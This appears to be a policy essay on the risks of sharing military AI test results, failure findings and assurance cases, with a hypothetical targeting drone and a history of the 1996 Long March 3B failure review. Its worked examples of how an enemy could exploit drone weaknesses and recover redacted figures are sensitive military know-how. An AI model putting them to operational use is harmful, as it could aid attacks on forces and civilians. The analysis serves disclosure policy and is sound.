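A single score can also hide a serious fault. A server that tested a network on MSTAR would have returned a score of 99 per cent without showing that the network relied on the grass in the background. Shaya's check for this fault requires training one network on the background alone and another on the vehicle alone, so the host would have to do the training itself. The host could also report separate scores for each season, angle and type of vehicle, which would make the test much more useful but would also show the recipient which of the giver's vehicles its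 drone has trouble recognising.

Some of the benefit of test data can be shared without sharing any pictures. Shaya derives a simple rule from the experiment with missing vehicle types. For each type it might name, the system compares the angle of the new image with the nearest angle in the library, and sends the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. A recipient could apply this rule to its own library. Its drone would defer to an analyst more often at unfamiliar angles, but would be no better at recognising the giver's tanks.

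## Do findings about failures tell an enemy how to defeat the system?

Suppose testers discover that a drone finds 90 per cent of tanks in most conditions, but only 30 per cent when there is snow on the ground and the camera sees the tank from a low angle. This finding fits in one sentence and contains no pictures or code. The drone's owner can use it to collect pictures of tanks in those conditions and retrain the model, or to order operators to fly higher over snow. Another developer can use it to check whether its own drone has the same fault. An enemy can use it by waiting for snow before moving its tanks and keeping them near air defences that force drones to fly low.

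If s is the share of 100 tank movements that take place in these conditions, the number of tanks the drone finds is

100 × [0.3s + 0.9(1 − s)]

If a fifth of the tank movements would happen in low-angle snow anyway, the drone finds 78 tanks. If the enemy reads the finding and raises that share to three-fifths, the drone finds 54. The drone is as good as before, but it finds almost a third fewer tanks. The size of the loss depends on how much worse the drone performs in bad conditions and how easily the enemy can bring them about. A fault that appears only after the drone's computer has run for a month without a restart would be of little use to an enemy.

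How useful a finding is to an enemy also depends on the type of error. A finding about missed tanks mostly helps the enemy, because a missed tank is not an accident. A finding that the drone mistakes snow-covered ambulances for tanks is much more useful for preventing accidents. An enemy could still use it to build dummies that draw the drone's missiles, but would not learn from it how to hide a tank.

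### What makes a finding dangerous

Some findings about failures are public. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets in satellite pictures and other data. According to Bloomberg figures from 2024, repeated in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent in snow. A likely cause is that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

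An enemy that reads that snow helps to hide tanks from Maven still wouldn't know which sensor fails, how much snow it takes or whether engineers have since fixed the problem. Each of those details would save the enemy some trial and error. Another developer needs much less detail to check for the same weakness. It can count the snowy pictures in its training data and test its model on some new ones.

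The danger also depends on how long the fault lasts. If an enemy needs two months to change how it moves its tanks, and the owner needs eight months to repair every drone, the enemy can exploit the fault for six months. If the owner needs only six weeks, it finishes the repair before the enemy can exploit the fault. If the fault appears only in snow, an enemy that learns of it in April can't use it until winter, but the owner may also have to wait until winter to photograph tanks in snow for the repair. An enemy can exploit a fault found in a prototype only if the fault remains in the version used in war.

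If both sides build on similar models and training images, they may share the fault, just as patterns that fool one model often fool another. Publishing the fault then exposes both sides' drones and does more harm to the side that relies on them more or repairs them more slowly. DARPA expects faults to carry over to some extent, though this is a planning assumption rather than a result. It reasons that because the ground vehicle and the drone in its SABER exercises differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, methods that work on both should also apply to new battlefield systems.

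### How the United States handles its test findings

American rules treat weaknesses as candidates for secrecy, but they don't make every test result secret. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), a manual for officials who write classification guides, tells them to consider what makes a system likely to fail, how knowing this would help an enemy plan countermeasures, and whether secrecy can protect the weakness or the weakness is inherent in the system. Its list of items that may need classifying includes limitations, failure rates and test results, and whether to classify them depends on how much damage disclosure would do.

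For AI, the value of keeping a weakness secret may depend a good deal on whether the weakness is inherent. If a drone keeps missing tanks in snow, enemy crews will probably notice after a few weeks of winter fighting, so secrecy would help the owner only for those weeks. The manual also requires each guide to give a date or event for declassification. In principle, an official could choose the repair of a fault as that event.

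The public has learned about many faults in American weapons from the annual reports of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently. The U.S. Code requires a director who sends Congress a classified or controlled report to send an unrestricted version too. "Controlled" information is unclassified, but the government limits who may see it.

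In 2021 the Pentagon's acting testing director, Raymond O'Toole, introduced a controlled version of the report for details he thought adversaries should not have. The public version left out more than 20 weapon programmes, including a troubled Marine Corps helicopter, according to Marine Corps Times' *Censoring weapons tests risks troops' lives, says Warren* (2022). In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), Mandy Smithberger of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight worried that the public report would be left with little useful content.

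DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes missile defence in a public chapter and leaves further information and recommendations to a classified report. The public chapter lists things the system has done, such as tracking a manoeuvring hypersonic missile and simulating an attack on it. DOT&E also reports that it has approved no operational test plan for the navy's uncrewed MQ-25 and has too little data to evaluate the aircraft. An enemy learns from this that the MQ-25 still needs proper testing, but not how to defeat it.

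On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of these reports. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The drone example shows how this could work. Suppose one report gives the drone's overall success rate as 78 per cent, another gives 90 per cent for ordinary conditions, and a third mentions that a fifth of the trials took place in low-angle snow. None of them gives the success rate x in low-angle snow, but a reader with all three can work it out:

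0.78 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × x, so x = 0.3

This is a good reason to check what a new report adds to the old ones, but a poor reason to remove reports that foreign intelligence services have had years to copy. POGO found that on 17 August, after the removal, anyone with the right web addresses could still open many of the files. It published its own archive, and it thinks the removal breaks the laws that require public reports.

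Secrecy can also reduce safety. Congress uses the reports to decide which weapons to fund, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and some critics suspect that officials want to avoid scrutiny. Deep staff cuts at DOT&E may do more harm than the missing links to the reports, because an enemy may be the first to find a fault that nobody on the American side has found. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two members of Congress quote a government audit that found the office's reorganisation had made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

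The Pentagon publishes general methods for testing AI more freely than findings, as with GARD's public tools and SABER's restricted attacks. It cleared its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for unlimited public release. DARPA plans to give SABER's attackers different amounts of information about their target, from full access to almost none, which should give some idea of how much it helps to keep weaknesses secret. If the attackers succeed with almost no information, hiding the details of a system's weaknesses won't protect it much.

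### Why the rules for software flaws fit badly

Computer security specialists have spent about 30 years working out how to publish flaws without helping attackers. Their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the public learns about it after the vendor has had time to repair it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar system for machine-learning models, with its own catalogue of flaws.

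This system is hard to apply even to civilian AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) foresaw a conflict with machine-learning researchers who post new weaknesses online before any vendor can respond. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that one flaw often affects several models or providers, so many organisations have to coordinate. It also argues that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If retraining raises the drone's success in snow from 30 to 75 per cent, an enemy still gains something by moving in snow, so it is hard to say when the owner has repaired the fault and can publish it.

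Repairing a military model also takes longer than patching most software. Engineers have to photograph the missing conditions, label the pictures, retrain the model and test it again in the other conditions, because retraining may have made it worse at something it used to do well. Officials then have to approve the new version, and technicians have to load it onto every drone. Fixing the snow fault would take far fewer pictures than the Chinese radar collection described earlier, but someone would still have to put tanks in snow and photograph them from the air.

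Some faults cannot be repaired because they come from the way models learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes patching a flaw from mitigating it. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes exploitation rarer or less harmful. Remediation can also mean taking the system out of use. For the drone, a mitigation might be a rule against flying low over snow. If a fault can only be mitigated, a policy of publishing faults only after repair would keep it secret for as long as the drone was in service.

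Operators need to know about such faults to follow the rule sensibly. One expert quoted in the paper argued that users should hear about inherent weaknesses in time to protect themselves. In an armed force, this means telling thousands of operators, any of whom might be captured or talk. The paper also warns that organisations may avoid looking for flaws if nobody has decided how to handle them.

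The biggest difference from ordinary software disclosure is who reads the report. Most people who read about a software flaw want to protect themselves from it, but a rival that receives a report about the giver's drone may have to fight that drone. If the fault is in the recipient's own system, the private first step of coordinated disclosure still makes sense, and the giver could tell only the recipient, as a security researcher tells a vendor. The recipient could then prevent an accident, but the giver would lose a way to defeat the system. That loss again matters much less for a missile warning system than for a drone that hunts the giver's tanks.

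### Leaving out what an enemy needs

A giver could describe a class of failure without its parameters, for example by warning that image recognisers often fail when the season and the camera angle both differ from those in the training pictures. Suppose the recipient would otherwise have to test all 144 combinations of four seasons, three camera angles, four backgrounds and three times of day, with 200 pictures of each, or 28,800 in total. With the warning, it can start with the 12 combinations of season and angle, which need 2,400 pictures. It can run these tests on its own drone, but not on the giver's unless it captures one, so the warning is more useful for preventing accidents than for planning attacks. A warning about missed targets may also help the recipient's drone find tanks in snow, so warnings about false alarms are safer to share.

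Failures of retired systems are safe to describe only if their replacements don't share them. A new drone may have a different airframe but use a model trained on the same summer pictures, so the giver would have to repeat the old test on it before publishing. Civilian failures are safer to describe. If a delivery robot mistakes a snow-covered ambulance for a lorry, a recipient can check its drone for the same mistake without learning anything about the giver's weapons. But civilian cases won't cover military radar or decoys, and recipients may learn little from them about deliberate attacks. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a public database of AI incidents contained only one deliberate incident that clearly matched the kind of attack researchers study.

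Sharing failure statistics without describing individual cases is safer still but prevents fewer accidents. If the giver discloses that its patrol drones pick the wrong target once in 1,000 missions, the recipient's engineers don't learn of any specific fault to fix in their own systems. The figure could still help in a crisis. If one of those drones hit a border post, the recipient's leaders would have some reason to believe it was a mistake, though they might suspect that the giver had published the figure to excuse a deliberate strike. The giver would also have to be careful about breaking the figure down by season or terrain, because a reader could then work out when or where the drones are weakest.

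A report published after the repair can include nearly everything, including the angle, the snow, the test that exposed the fault and how the engineers fixed it. A recipient whose drone has the same fault would find this form of report the most useful, provided that it arrives in time. Waiting for the repair protects the giver only if the repair works and has reached every drone, including those sold to allies. It doesn't stop the recipient's drone from becoming more effective. If the fault made drones miss tanks, the report would help the recipient find the giver's tanks in winter. If the fault made them attack ambulances, the recipient would mainly learn to avoid those attacks, though it might also save some missiles for other targets.

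## What do test plans and assurance cases reveal about how a force will fight?

A drone's test documents can help an enemy even if the drone passes every test, because they describe the war its owner expects to fight. Before the trials, testers write a test plan setting out what they will do and what counts as a pass. Engineers then use the results to argue, in an assurance case, that the drone is safe enough for a particular use. Both documents contain facts about missions, enemies and orders that armed forces normally keep secret, though they contain little about how to build a drone.

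### Why testers need operational facts

A drone's overall success rate depends on where it flies, so testers can't calculate one without deciding on a mix of conditions. Suppose a drone finds 95 per cent of tanks in open country and 60 per cent in towns, and the pass mark is 85 per cent. It scores 88 per cent and passes if 80 per cent of its missions are in open country, but scores 77.5 per cent and fails if only half are. The planner therefore has to write down the expected mix of missions, which is a forecast of where the force will fight. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), American planners can take this mix from a document that describes a weapon's wartime use, including how often each type of mission is likely to occur.

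The manual's template for a complete test plan requires the planner to name the theatres of operation, the units that will use the weapon, the threats it will meet and the performance it must achieve. For each trial, the planner gives the conditions, the simulated enemy defences and the number of runs. The planner also lists the enemy equipment needed for the trials and describes the limitations of any stand-ins. If the testers use a stand-in for a rival's newest jammer, the rival can guess that they have no real one. A rival could also estimate from the schedule when the weapon will enter service. The plan includes contact details for leading members of the test team, whom a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit or hack.

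A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), adds requirements for AI. The test plan must include a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, performance and limits. Testers also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and base it on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. The test pictures for a drone might therefore show the terrain, season and opponent of an actual war plan.

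The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires similar facts for assurance. Project teams must define the operational design domain, the environment in which they have shown that the AI performs acceptably. They must record the AI's known errors and weaknesses, and show that it behaves safely if it strays outside that environment. They must also consider whether it should then stop safely or keep operating. An enemy who knew which they had chosen could push the drone outside that environment and predict what it would do.

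When the ministry buys a civilian robot, the team has to identify the "military delta", the ways military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for. For a delivery drone, the list might include smoke, jamming and landing without lights. A rival that read the list would learn how the force planned to move supplies at the front.

### An invented assurance case

The table contains part of an assurance case for a hypothetical armed drone. It starts with the top claim, and each sub-claim has its evidence below it.

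| Part of the case | Text | What a foreign analyst would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The drone is acceptably safe for attacking armoured vehicles in the conditions below | The force plans to use it against tanks |
| Conditions of use | Farmland within 40 km of the launch point, in daylight, from April to October | Launch crews have to come within 40 km of their targets, and the approval excludes towns, nights and winter |
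| Sub-claim 1 | The model flags fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as targets | How much error the force tolerates in the model |
| Evidence | It flagged 20 of 3,000 civilian vehicles in trials | How often the model makes this mistake, and how thoroughly the force tested it |
| Sub-claim 2 | An operator watches each target for at least 8 seconds before approving an attack, and rejects at least 9 in 10 false alarms | The rule for opening fire, and how long a target has to stay in view |
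| Evidence | Operators handling one drone each rejected 280 of 300 false alarms | The number of trained operators may limit how many drones can attack at once |
| Sub-claim 3 | If the radio link fails for 10 seconds, the drone breaks off its attack and flies home | The drone depends on communications, and 10 seconds of jamming will stop an attack |
| Evidence | It did so in all 200 trials | The enemy can count on this response |
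| Assumption | Satellite navigation works throughout the flight | The force does not expect to face an enemy that can block or fake satellite signals there |
| Residual risk | The divisional commander accepts at most 1 wrongly approved attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles seen | How much civilian harm the force tolerates, and who has the authority to accept it |

The residual risk follows from the first two sub-claims. If the model flags at most 1 in 100 civilian vehicles and the operator wrongly approves at most 1 in 10 of those, then at most 1 in 1,000 will be attacked by mistake. To allow for chance, the model's error rate in testing must be somewhat lower than 1 in 100. With 20 errors in 3,000 trials, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100.

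An enemy could use several of these lines to plan its tactics. A tank moving at 36 km/h covers 80 metres in 8 seconds, so its crew could choose a route with no gap between trees longer than 80 metres. The enemy could also jam the radio link and follow the drone home to find its launch crew. This would make the enemy's forces more effective against the drone's owner without improving the enemy's own drones. Handing over the completed case therefore fails the separability test, even though the case contains no code, pictures or designs.

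The analyst could also draw the wrong conclusions. The case might exclude winter because the drone fails in snow, or because the testers haven't finished their winter trials. Commanders may ignore the limits in wartime, and forces don't always follow their own rules even in peacetime. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found Pentagon AI projects sometimes depart from the department's guidelines. A careful enemy would treat a stolen assurance case as a list of guesses to check, which would still save it a lot of time.

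### The empty template

If the giver removes the facts from the fragment, the top claim becomes "the [system] is acceptably safe for [task] in [conditions of use]". The claim about the radio link becomes "if [connection] fails for [time], the system will [response]". A reader can tell that the force has considered lost connections, as any competent force would, but not how long they would have to jam one to trigger the response.

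Researchers at the University of York have published a full method of this kind, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages begin with working out what the model must do for the whole system to be safe, continue through data, training and verification, and end with installing the model. Each stage has a pattern of claims and evidence, with blanks for the details. Engineers could use the same patterns for a hospital scanner and an armed drone. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning part of a system, so in the fragment it would help with the first sub-claim but not with the operator or the radio link.

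Britain and the United States both publish templates and rules. The UK Ministry of Defence calls Part 1 of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The public version replaces references to other internal policies with a stock phrase, which the ministry says does not materially change the content. Part 2, which contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a research tool developed with the ministry's scientists. The AI Practitioner's Handbook, from Britain's Defence AI Centre, is also public and covers the whole life of an AI system, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

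The Pentagon cleared both of its manuals for public release. In July 2026 they were still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, with no changes since December 2024. (The Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since 2025.) The Department of Defense (2025) also issued a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, to go with its earlier one on AI.

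Some of this guidance is already dated. The test-plan manual refers to a process for setting weapon requirements that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university. A month earlier, GAO, Congress's audit office, made 13 recommendations for updating the department's testing policies, calling for testers to help plan purchases, repeated testing with digital copies of weapons, and regular advice from users. The department agreed fully with seven. These changes would affect when testing happens and who takes part, but a completed plan would still need to name missions and threats.

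Even an empty template can reveal gaps in a force's testing. The AI manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, and the Department of Defense says it will extend the manual when test procedures for them mature. A rival can infer that in late 2024 the American forces had no settled way to test an AI pilot trained in a simulator. The Pentagon also treats some procedures as sensitive. Readers need an official certificate to open one manual on its list of issuances, which covers managing nuclear weapons through their life cycle.

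Publication is therefore good evidence that a government thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but not that it saw no risk. Both governments need contractors to know the rules, and the British ministry also wants to reassure Parliament, the public and its NATO allies. None of these reasons requires publishing a completed assurance case. JSP 936 warns that combining data can justify greater secrecy than any single item needs. That warning applies equally to the ten lines in the fragment.

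### Can disclosure correct false fears?

A force may have reason to disclose some of the facts in a completed case, because secrecy can be dangerous if a rival assumes something worse than the truth. Suppose the drone patrols a disputed border and the rival believes it attacks on its own when it loses contact with its operator. During a crisis, a thunderstorm cuts the link. The rival's commanders might shoot the drone down, or attack its base before it could fire. They would have less reason to do either if they knew that an operator approves every attack and that the drone flies home when the link fails.

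The line about lost links would reassure the rival most, but it also shows the rival how to stop an attack. The giver can reduce this problem by disclosing that the drone never attacks without a working link and leaving out the "10 seconds", which mainly helps someone setting up a jammer. The rule alone still addresses the fear of an uncontrolled attack. It also shows that jamming works, but most enemies would try jamming anyway, so the giver loses little.

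Accepted error rates and conditions of use are harder to disclose safely. If the enemy knows that a system isn't approved for use in towns, it can move its headquarters into one. If it knows how much civilian harm the commander will accept, it can park its tanks among buses so that attacking them would exceed the limit. That would endanger the civilians the limit is meant to protect. A restriction that applies only in peacetime is safer to share. If a state tells a rival that its armed drones stay 20 km from the border unless war breaks out, the rival gains some warning of an attack but learns little about how to defeat the drones once fighting starts.

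The rival also has to believe what it reads. It can watch whether drones stay away from the border, and it might see one fly home after losing its link. But it can't see whether an operator really watches each target for 8 seconds, and the disclosing state could change the software or the orders overnight. Disclosure is therefore most useful for peacetime behaviour that the rival can observe repeatedly, and least useful for assuring it of what the drone will do in a war.

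### What a redacted case proves

The giver could publish the fragment with the sensitive facts blacked out, but it would have to do more than remove the obvious numbers. Suppose it hides the accepted error rate p but leaves in a requirement for 300 trials without an error, to give 95 per cent confidence. A reader can recover the rate from

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The headings can also reveal how the drone will be used. If the assurance case has a section on daylight and none on darkness, a reader may guess that the drone doesn't attack at night.

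A well-redacted assurance case shows a rival which dangers the state that shares it claims to have considered, and how that state connects its claims to evidence. It doesn't show that the claims are true, or even that anyone ran the tests, because an official could have written the same text without testing the drone. Members of that state's parliament with access to the full version can check much more, and so can an ally that has to fly its own aircraft near the drone. Their approval might reassure the public, but a rival has little reason to trust another state's politicians or allies.

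A neutral inspector trusted by both sides could read the full case, choose some of the trials to repeat, and report only whether the results matched. The rival would have evidence that the tests took place and that the published claims agreed with them. The giver would have to trust the inspector with its plans for the drone, much as a recipient must trust the host of a test server with its model.

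The giver could also prove when it wrote the case by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the drone later attacked a border post by mistake, the giver could release the page on lost links, and the rival could check that it wasn't written afterwards as an excuse. The giver would need to add a long random string to each page before making the fingerprint. Otherwise the rival could fill the gap in a redacted page with every plausible number until one produced the matching code.

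## Did American reviews of Chinese rocket failures improve Chinese missiles?

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over as it left the launch pad and crashed into a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708. Western engineers then reviewed China's investigation of the crash, and officials and politicians in Washington argued for years about whether the engineers had helped China build better nuclear missiles. The case is the closest historical test of whether helping a rival diagnose failures and control quality strengthens its weapons.

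The argument arose because China's space rockets and long-range missiles have much in common. *China* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that most Long March rockets use the booster of the CSS-4, a nuclear missile. It also reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 categories of technology. Six, including engines and propellants, are the same in rockets and missiles. Four, including guidance, are similar, and only the warhead is unique to missiles.

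### Why China accepted a review

Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures. In March 1996 they told the state company that sold the launches that they would not insure the next launch unless outsiders reviewed its investigation. The company invited Wah Lim, a senior engineer at Loral, which had built the satellite, to chair a committee. The other members came from Loral, Hughes (another American satellite maker), and European industry.

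The committee met Chinese engineers in California in late April and in Beijing a week later, where it also toured the workshop that assembled the guidance unit. In May a Loral employee faxed the committee's report of about 200 pages to China. Loral had no US government licence for any of this. A Pentagon official read about the report in a trade newspaper and called the company, and the government ordered Loral to stop.

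### Inner frame or follow-up frame?

A rocket's guidance system uses an inertial measurement unit to work out which way the rocket is pointing. Inside the unit, gyroscopes hold a small platform steady while the rocket turns around it. The platform sits in nested frames that can each turn about one axis. Motors move the frames, and sensors measure their angles. In the Long March 3B, a motor turned one of these, the follow-up frame, to keep up with the rocket's movements. If that motor lost power, the platform would tilt and the rocket would steer by a false reference.

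By late March, Chinese investigators had four possible explanations: a broken wire to the inner frame's motor, a jammed inner frame, an open circuit in the follow-up frame, or damage from harsh flight conditions. At the Beijing meeting, they argued for the broken wire. The rocket had veered three times, about seven seconds apart, so they supposed the wire had disconnected and reconnected three times.

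The committee thought this unlikely and suggested that a single break would explain the flight more simply. The Chinese simulation had also reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds. Most importantly, the angle sensor on the follow-up frame had sent a flat signal for the whole flight, although the frame should have been swinging back and forth. The Chinese engineers treated the signal as bad data. The committee asked them to explain it and to test for a fault in the follow-up frame as well as the inner one.

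The flat signal turned out to be accurate. That autumn China announced that joints between gold and aluminium had deteriorated inside the amplifier powering the follow-up frame's motor. The motor had received no current, so the frame had not moved.

### What the committee recommended

Most of the committee's advice would apply to any complicated machine:

- explain the rocket's behaviour over the whole flight, first with mathematics and then by running real hardware in a simulation;
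- study the wiring of the frame's motor, so that movement does not strain the soldered joints;
- set higher quality standards in manufacturing and keep to them;
- check whether the tests of electronic parts are as harsh as a real flight;
- improve safety at the launch site;
- train staff regularly in cleanliness and careful handling;
- add back-up parts, so that one failure cannot destroy the rocket.

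Only the advice about wiring concerned the design of a particular part. In April 1997 China presented 44 corrective actions, which together addressed all of the committee's recommendations. China's list from a year earlier, before the committee met, was much shorter and clearly matched only two of the 44. Loral denied that its involvement had led to any of the improvements.

The timing suggests that the committee had some influence, but China had other reasons to act. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) noted that the corrective actions mostly meant more management attention to design reviews, testing and quality control. They thought any organisation would respond this way to a string of failures.

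### What American officials concluded

Several US agencies assessed the damage, and they did not fully agree.

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | CIA | The report disclosed no significant missile technology; the agency looked only at proliferation |
| August 1996 | Defense Department | The committee very likely led China to the true cause, with a potential for moderate harm to US security |
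| March 1997 | State Department | The information could significantly improve the production and reliability of the Long March 3B's guidance system |
| May 1997 | Defense Department's technology security office | The help was likely to make China's rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable |
| July 1998 | Team from several agencies | China may have found the cause sooner, and the advice could strengthen its design and testing |

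The 1998 team doubted that China would put this particular guidance unit in future long-range missiles. Its greatest concern was the "exposure of the PRC to Western diagnostic processes", because Chinese engineers could apply the methods they had learned for investigating failures to any rocket or missile. Knowing about the bad joints would help only with equipment that contained them.

A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox was more alarmed, and judged in its 1999 report that China could adapt the guidance unit for a new missile launched from a lorry. Johnston and colleagues called this overly speculative, because such a missile accelerates harder than a space rocket and is shaken on the road. Spratt, a member of the committee, wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that China's rockets and missiles might have become more reliable but had not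 gained range, payload or accuracy. The committee's report also helped to halt exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

Better reliability alone can still strengthen a missile force considerably. Johnston and colleagues put China's force at fewer than 30 intercontinental missiles. If it had 25, each with an 86 per cent chance of working (the rates here are invented), about 21 or 22 would work. If better quality control raised the rate to 96 per cent, about 24 would work. At the old rate, China would have needed 28 missiles to have 24 that worked.

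However, the published assessments mostly describe what might happen, and none identifies a missile test that succeeded because of the committee's advice. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, came closest to describing an actual gain. According to Kan, Prueher said in 1998 that any transfers connected with satellite launches had helped China solve a guidance problem in one missile sooner, but had improved its missiles only "incrementally".

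### The earlier Hughes reviews

Hughes had already helped China investigate two failures of another rocket, the Long March 2E. The failures destroyed the Optus B2 satellite in December 1992 and the Apstar 2 satellite in January 1995. Hughes concluded both times that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during launch, had given way in strong winter winds. Chinese officials denied that their rocket was at fault.

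After the first failure, Hughes suggested ways to strengthen the fairing's structure, but Chinese engineers added rivets instead. The next Hughes satellite launched safely in August 1994, but the one after it, Apstar 2, failed in exactly the same way as Optus B2, according to Johnston and colleagues. This shows that a recipient can get good advice about a fault and gain little from it, in this case partly because accepting the advice meant accepting the blame. One such case can't prove, however, that Hughes's design would have survived the winter winds.

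The second review covered engineering methods in more depth. A rocket and its satellite shake each other during flight, so engineers calculate the forces on both together, using a method called coupled loads analysis. Pentagon reviewers concluded in 1998 that Hughes had shown China how to correct "oversimplified" mathematical models of these forces. They thought this might contribute to China's missiles but had probably not changed the strategic balance.

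US agencies disagreed about how much the Hughes reviews might help China's missile programme, but they agreed that any gain would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy. China's missiles did not use fairings at the time, though a future submarine-launched missile might. The specific advice therefore probably helped little, and the general lessons about investigating failures remain the larger worry.

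### China's reply

The Chinese government answered the Cox report in 1999. The part of its reply that deals with the rocket failures, *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, maintains that Chinese engineers found the 1996 fault entirely by themselves. It gives this timetable:

| Date in 1996 | What Chinese engineers did |
|---|---|
| End of March | Listed the follow-up frame among four possible causes |
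| 9 April | Decided to simulate a fault in the follow-up frame, using some real hardware |
| 16 April | Began writing the test guidelines and preparing the equipment |
| Mid-May | Ran the simulation and ruled out the inner frame |
| 17 June to 6 July | Traced the fault to the joints in the amplifier |

The Chinese government argued that the committee worked for only four days, saw only part of the evidence, and could not have located a bad joint inside an amplifier. It also argued that its own engineers had more than 40 years of experience and a complete set of methods for diagnosing failures. As for the Hughes reviews, a Chinese journal had described the disputed modelling method in 1980, and a university textbook covered it a few years later.

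This is partly convincing. The Americans agreed that the follow-up frame was already on China's list in March, so the committee did not introduce the idea. American investigators also put the start of China's tests of the frame at about 20 May, ten days after the final report arrived. If the equipment took a month to prepare, Chinese engineers must have started preparing it before they saw either the draft or the final report.

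But the reply does not explain why the same engineers told the committee in Beijing that they had ruled out the follow-up frame. It states that they shared only results that tests had proved, yet by its own timetable the decisive test was still two weeks away. One committee member later said that, without the review, China would have stuck to its first explanation. A delay of a few weeks would have mattered less, because the next Long March 3B did not fly until August 1997, which gave Chinese engineers 15 months to find the fault unaided. But if they had settled on the wrong cause, they might have strengthened the inner frame's wiring and launched again with the same bad joints.

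Johnston and colleagues took a position between the two governments. They agreed with the 1998 team that China may have found the cause sooner because of the committee, but thought some junior Chinese engineers must already have been unhappy with an explanation that did not fit the data. In their view, the committee did straightforward engineering analysis, and China's useful lesson was that the committee's Western members would not accept a finding that left even a small discrepancy unexplained.

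### Did the rockets become more reliable?

China's launch record improved after the reviews. Kan counted 28 successful launches in a row from 20 October 1996 to the autumn of 2003. To judge whether this was luck, one needs to know how often the rockets worked before. The Chinese reply gives 57 Long March launches and 6 failures between 1970 and May 1999, a success rate of 89.5 per cent. If that rate had stayed the same, the chance of 28 successes in a row would have been

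0.895^28 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 per cent.

This overstates the role of luck, because about 14 of the 57 launches were part of the run of successes itself. Without them, China had 37 successes in 43 launches, or 86 per cent, and the chance of the run falls to 1.5 per cent.

The choice of starting date, however, makes the record look better, because the run of successes begins just after a failure. In August 1996, three months after the committee sent its report, a Long March 3 left the Chinasat-7 satellite in the wrong orbit. Counting from the report instead of from October gives 29 successes in 30 launches.

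| Earlier launches used for comparison | Success rate | Later launches | Chance of doing as well with no real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 up to May 1999 | 89.5% | 28 successes out of 28 | 4.4% |
| The 43 before the run began | 86.0% | 28 successes out of 28 | 1.5% |
| The 41 before the committee's report | 87.8% | 29 successes out of 30 | 10% |

The last row is probably too harsh on the committee, since China could hardly have followed all its advice by August. All three rows also use the earlier success rate as if it were exact, although it is based on only a few dozen launches. The rockets probably did become more reliable, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

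A change in the mix of rockets does not explain the improvement. At least seven launches in the run used versions of the Long March 2C, which had never failed. Without that rocket, the record was 23 successes in 29 launches before the run and 21 in 21 during it. At the earlier success rate, 21 straight successes would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

We cannot tell from the run why the rockets improved. The corrected amplifier could have helped only rockets that used the same guidance unit. Better quality control could have helped all of them, but China might have introduced it anyway after losing three American-built satellites in 38 months. The insurers also contributed, because China could not sell launches without satisfying them. A space rocket's record is only indirect evidence about missiles, which sit in storage for years and then have to work at short notice.

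### Expert help with public information

Loral settled with the US government in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Under its agreement with the U.S. Department of State, the total penalty was $20 million. Loral had to pay the department $14 million over seven years, and the department suspended the other $6 million on condition that Loral spent it on complying with export rules. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) reports the full amount as the fine, while Kan describes a $14 million fine within a $20 million settlement. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in 2003.

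In the same agreement, Loral accepted that helping a foreign state with a rocket can require a licence even if all the information involved is public. At the committee's first meeting, however, a Loral manager had told members that they could ask questions and discuss public information without a licence. But their most useful contribution may have been a question about the flat signal. The general rule that investigators should account for all their data is in textbooks, but the committee's members knew which piece of data the Chinese engineers had failed to account for.

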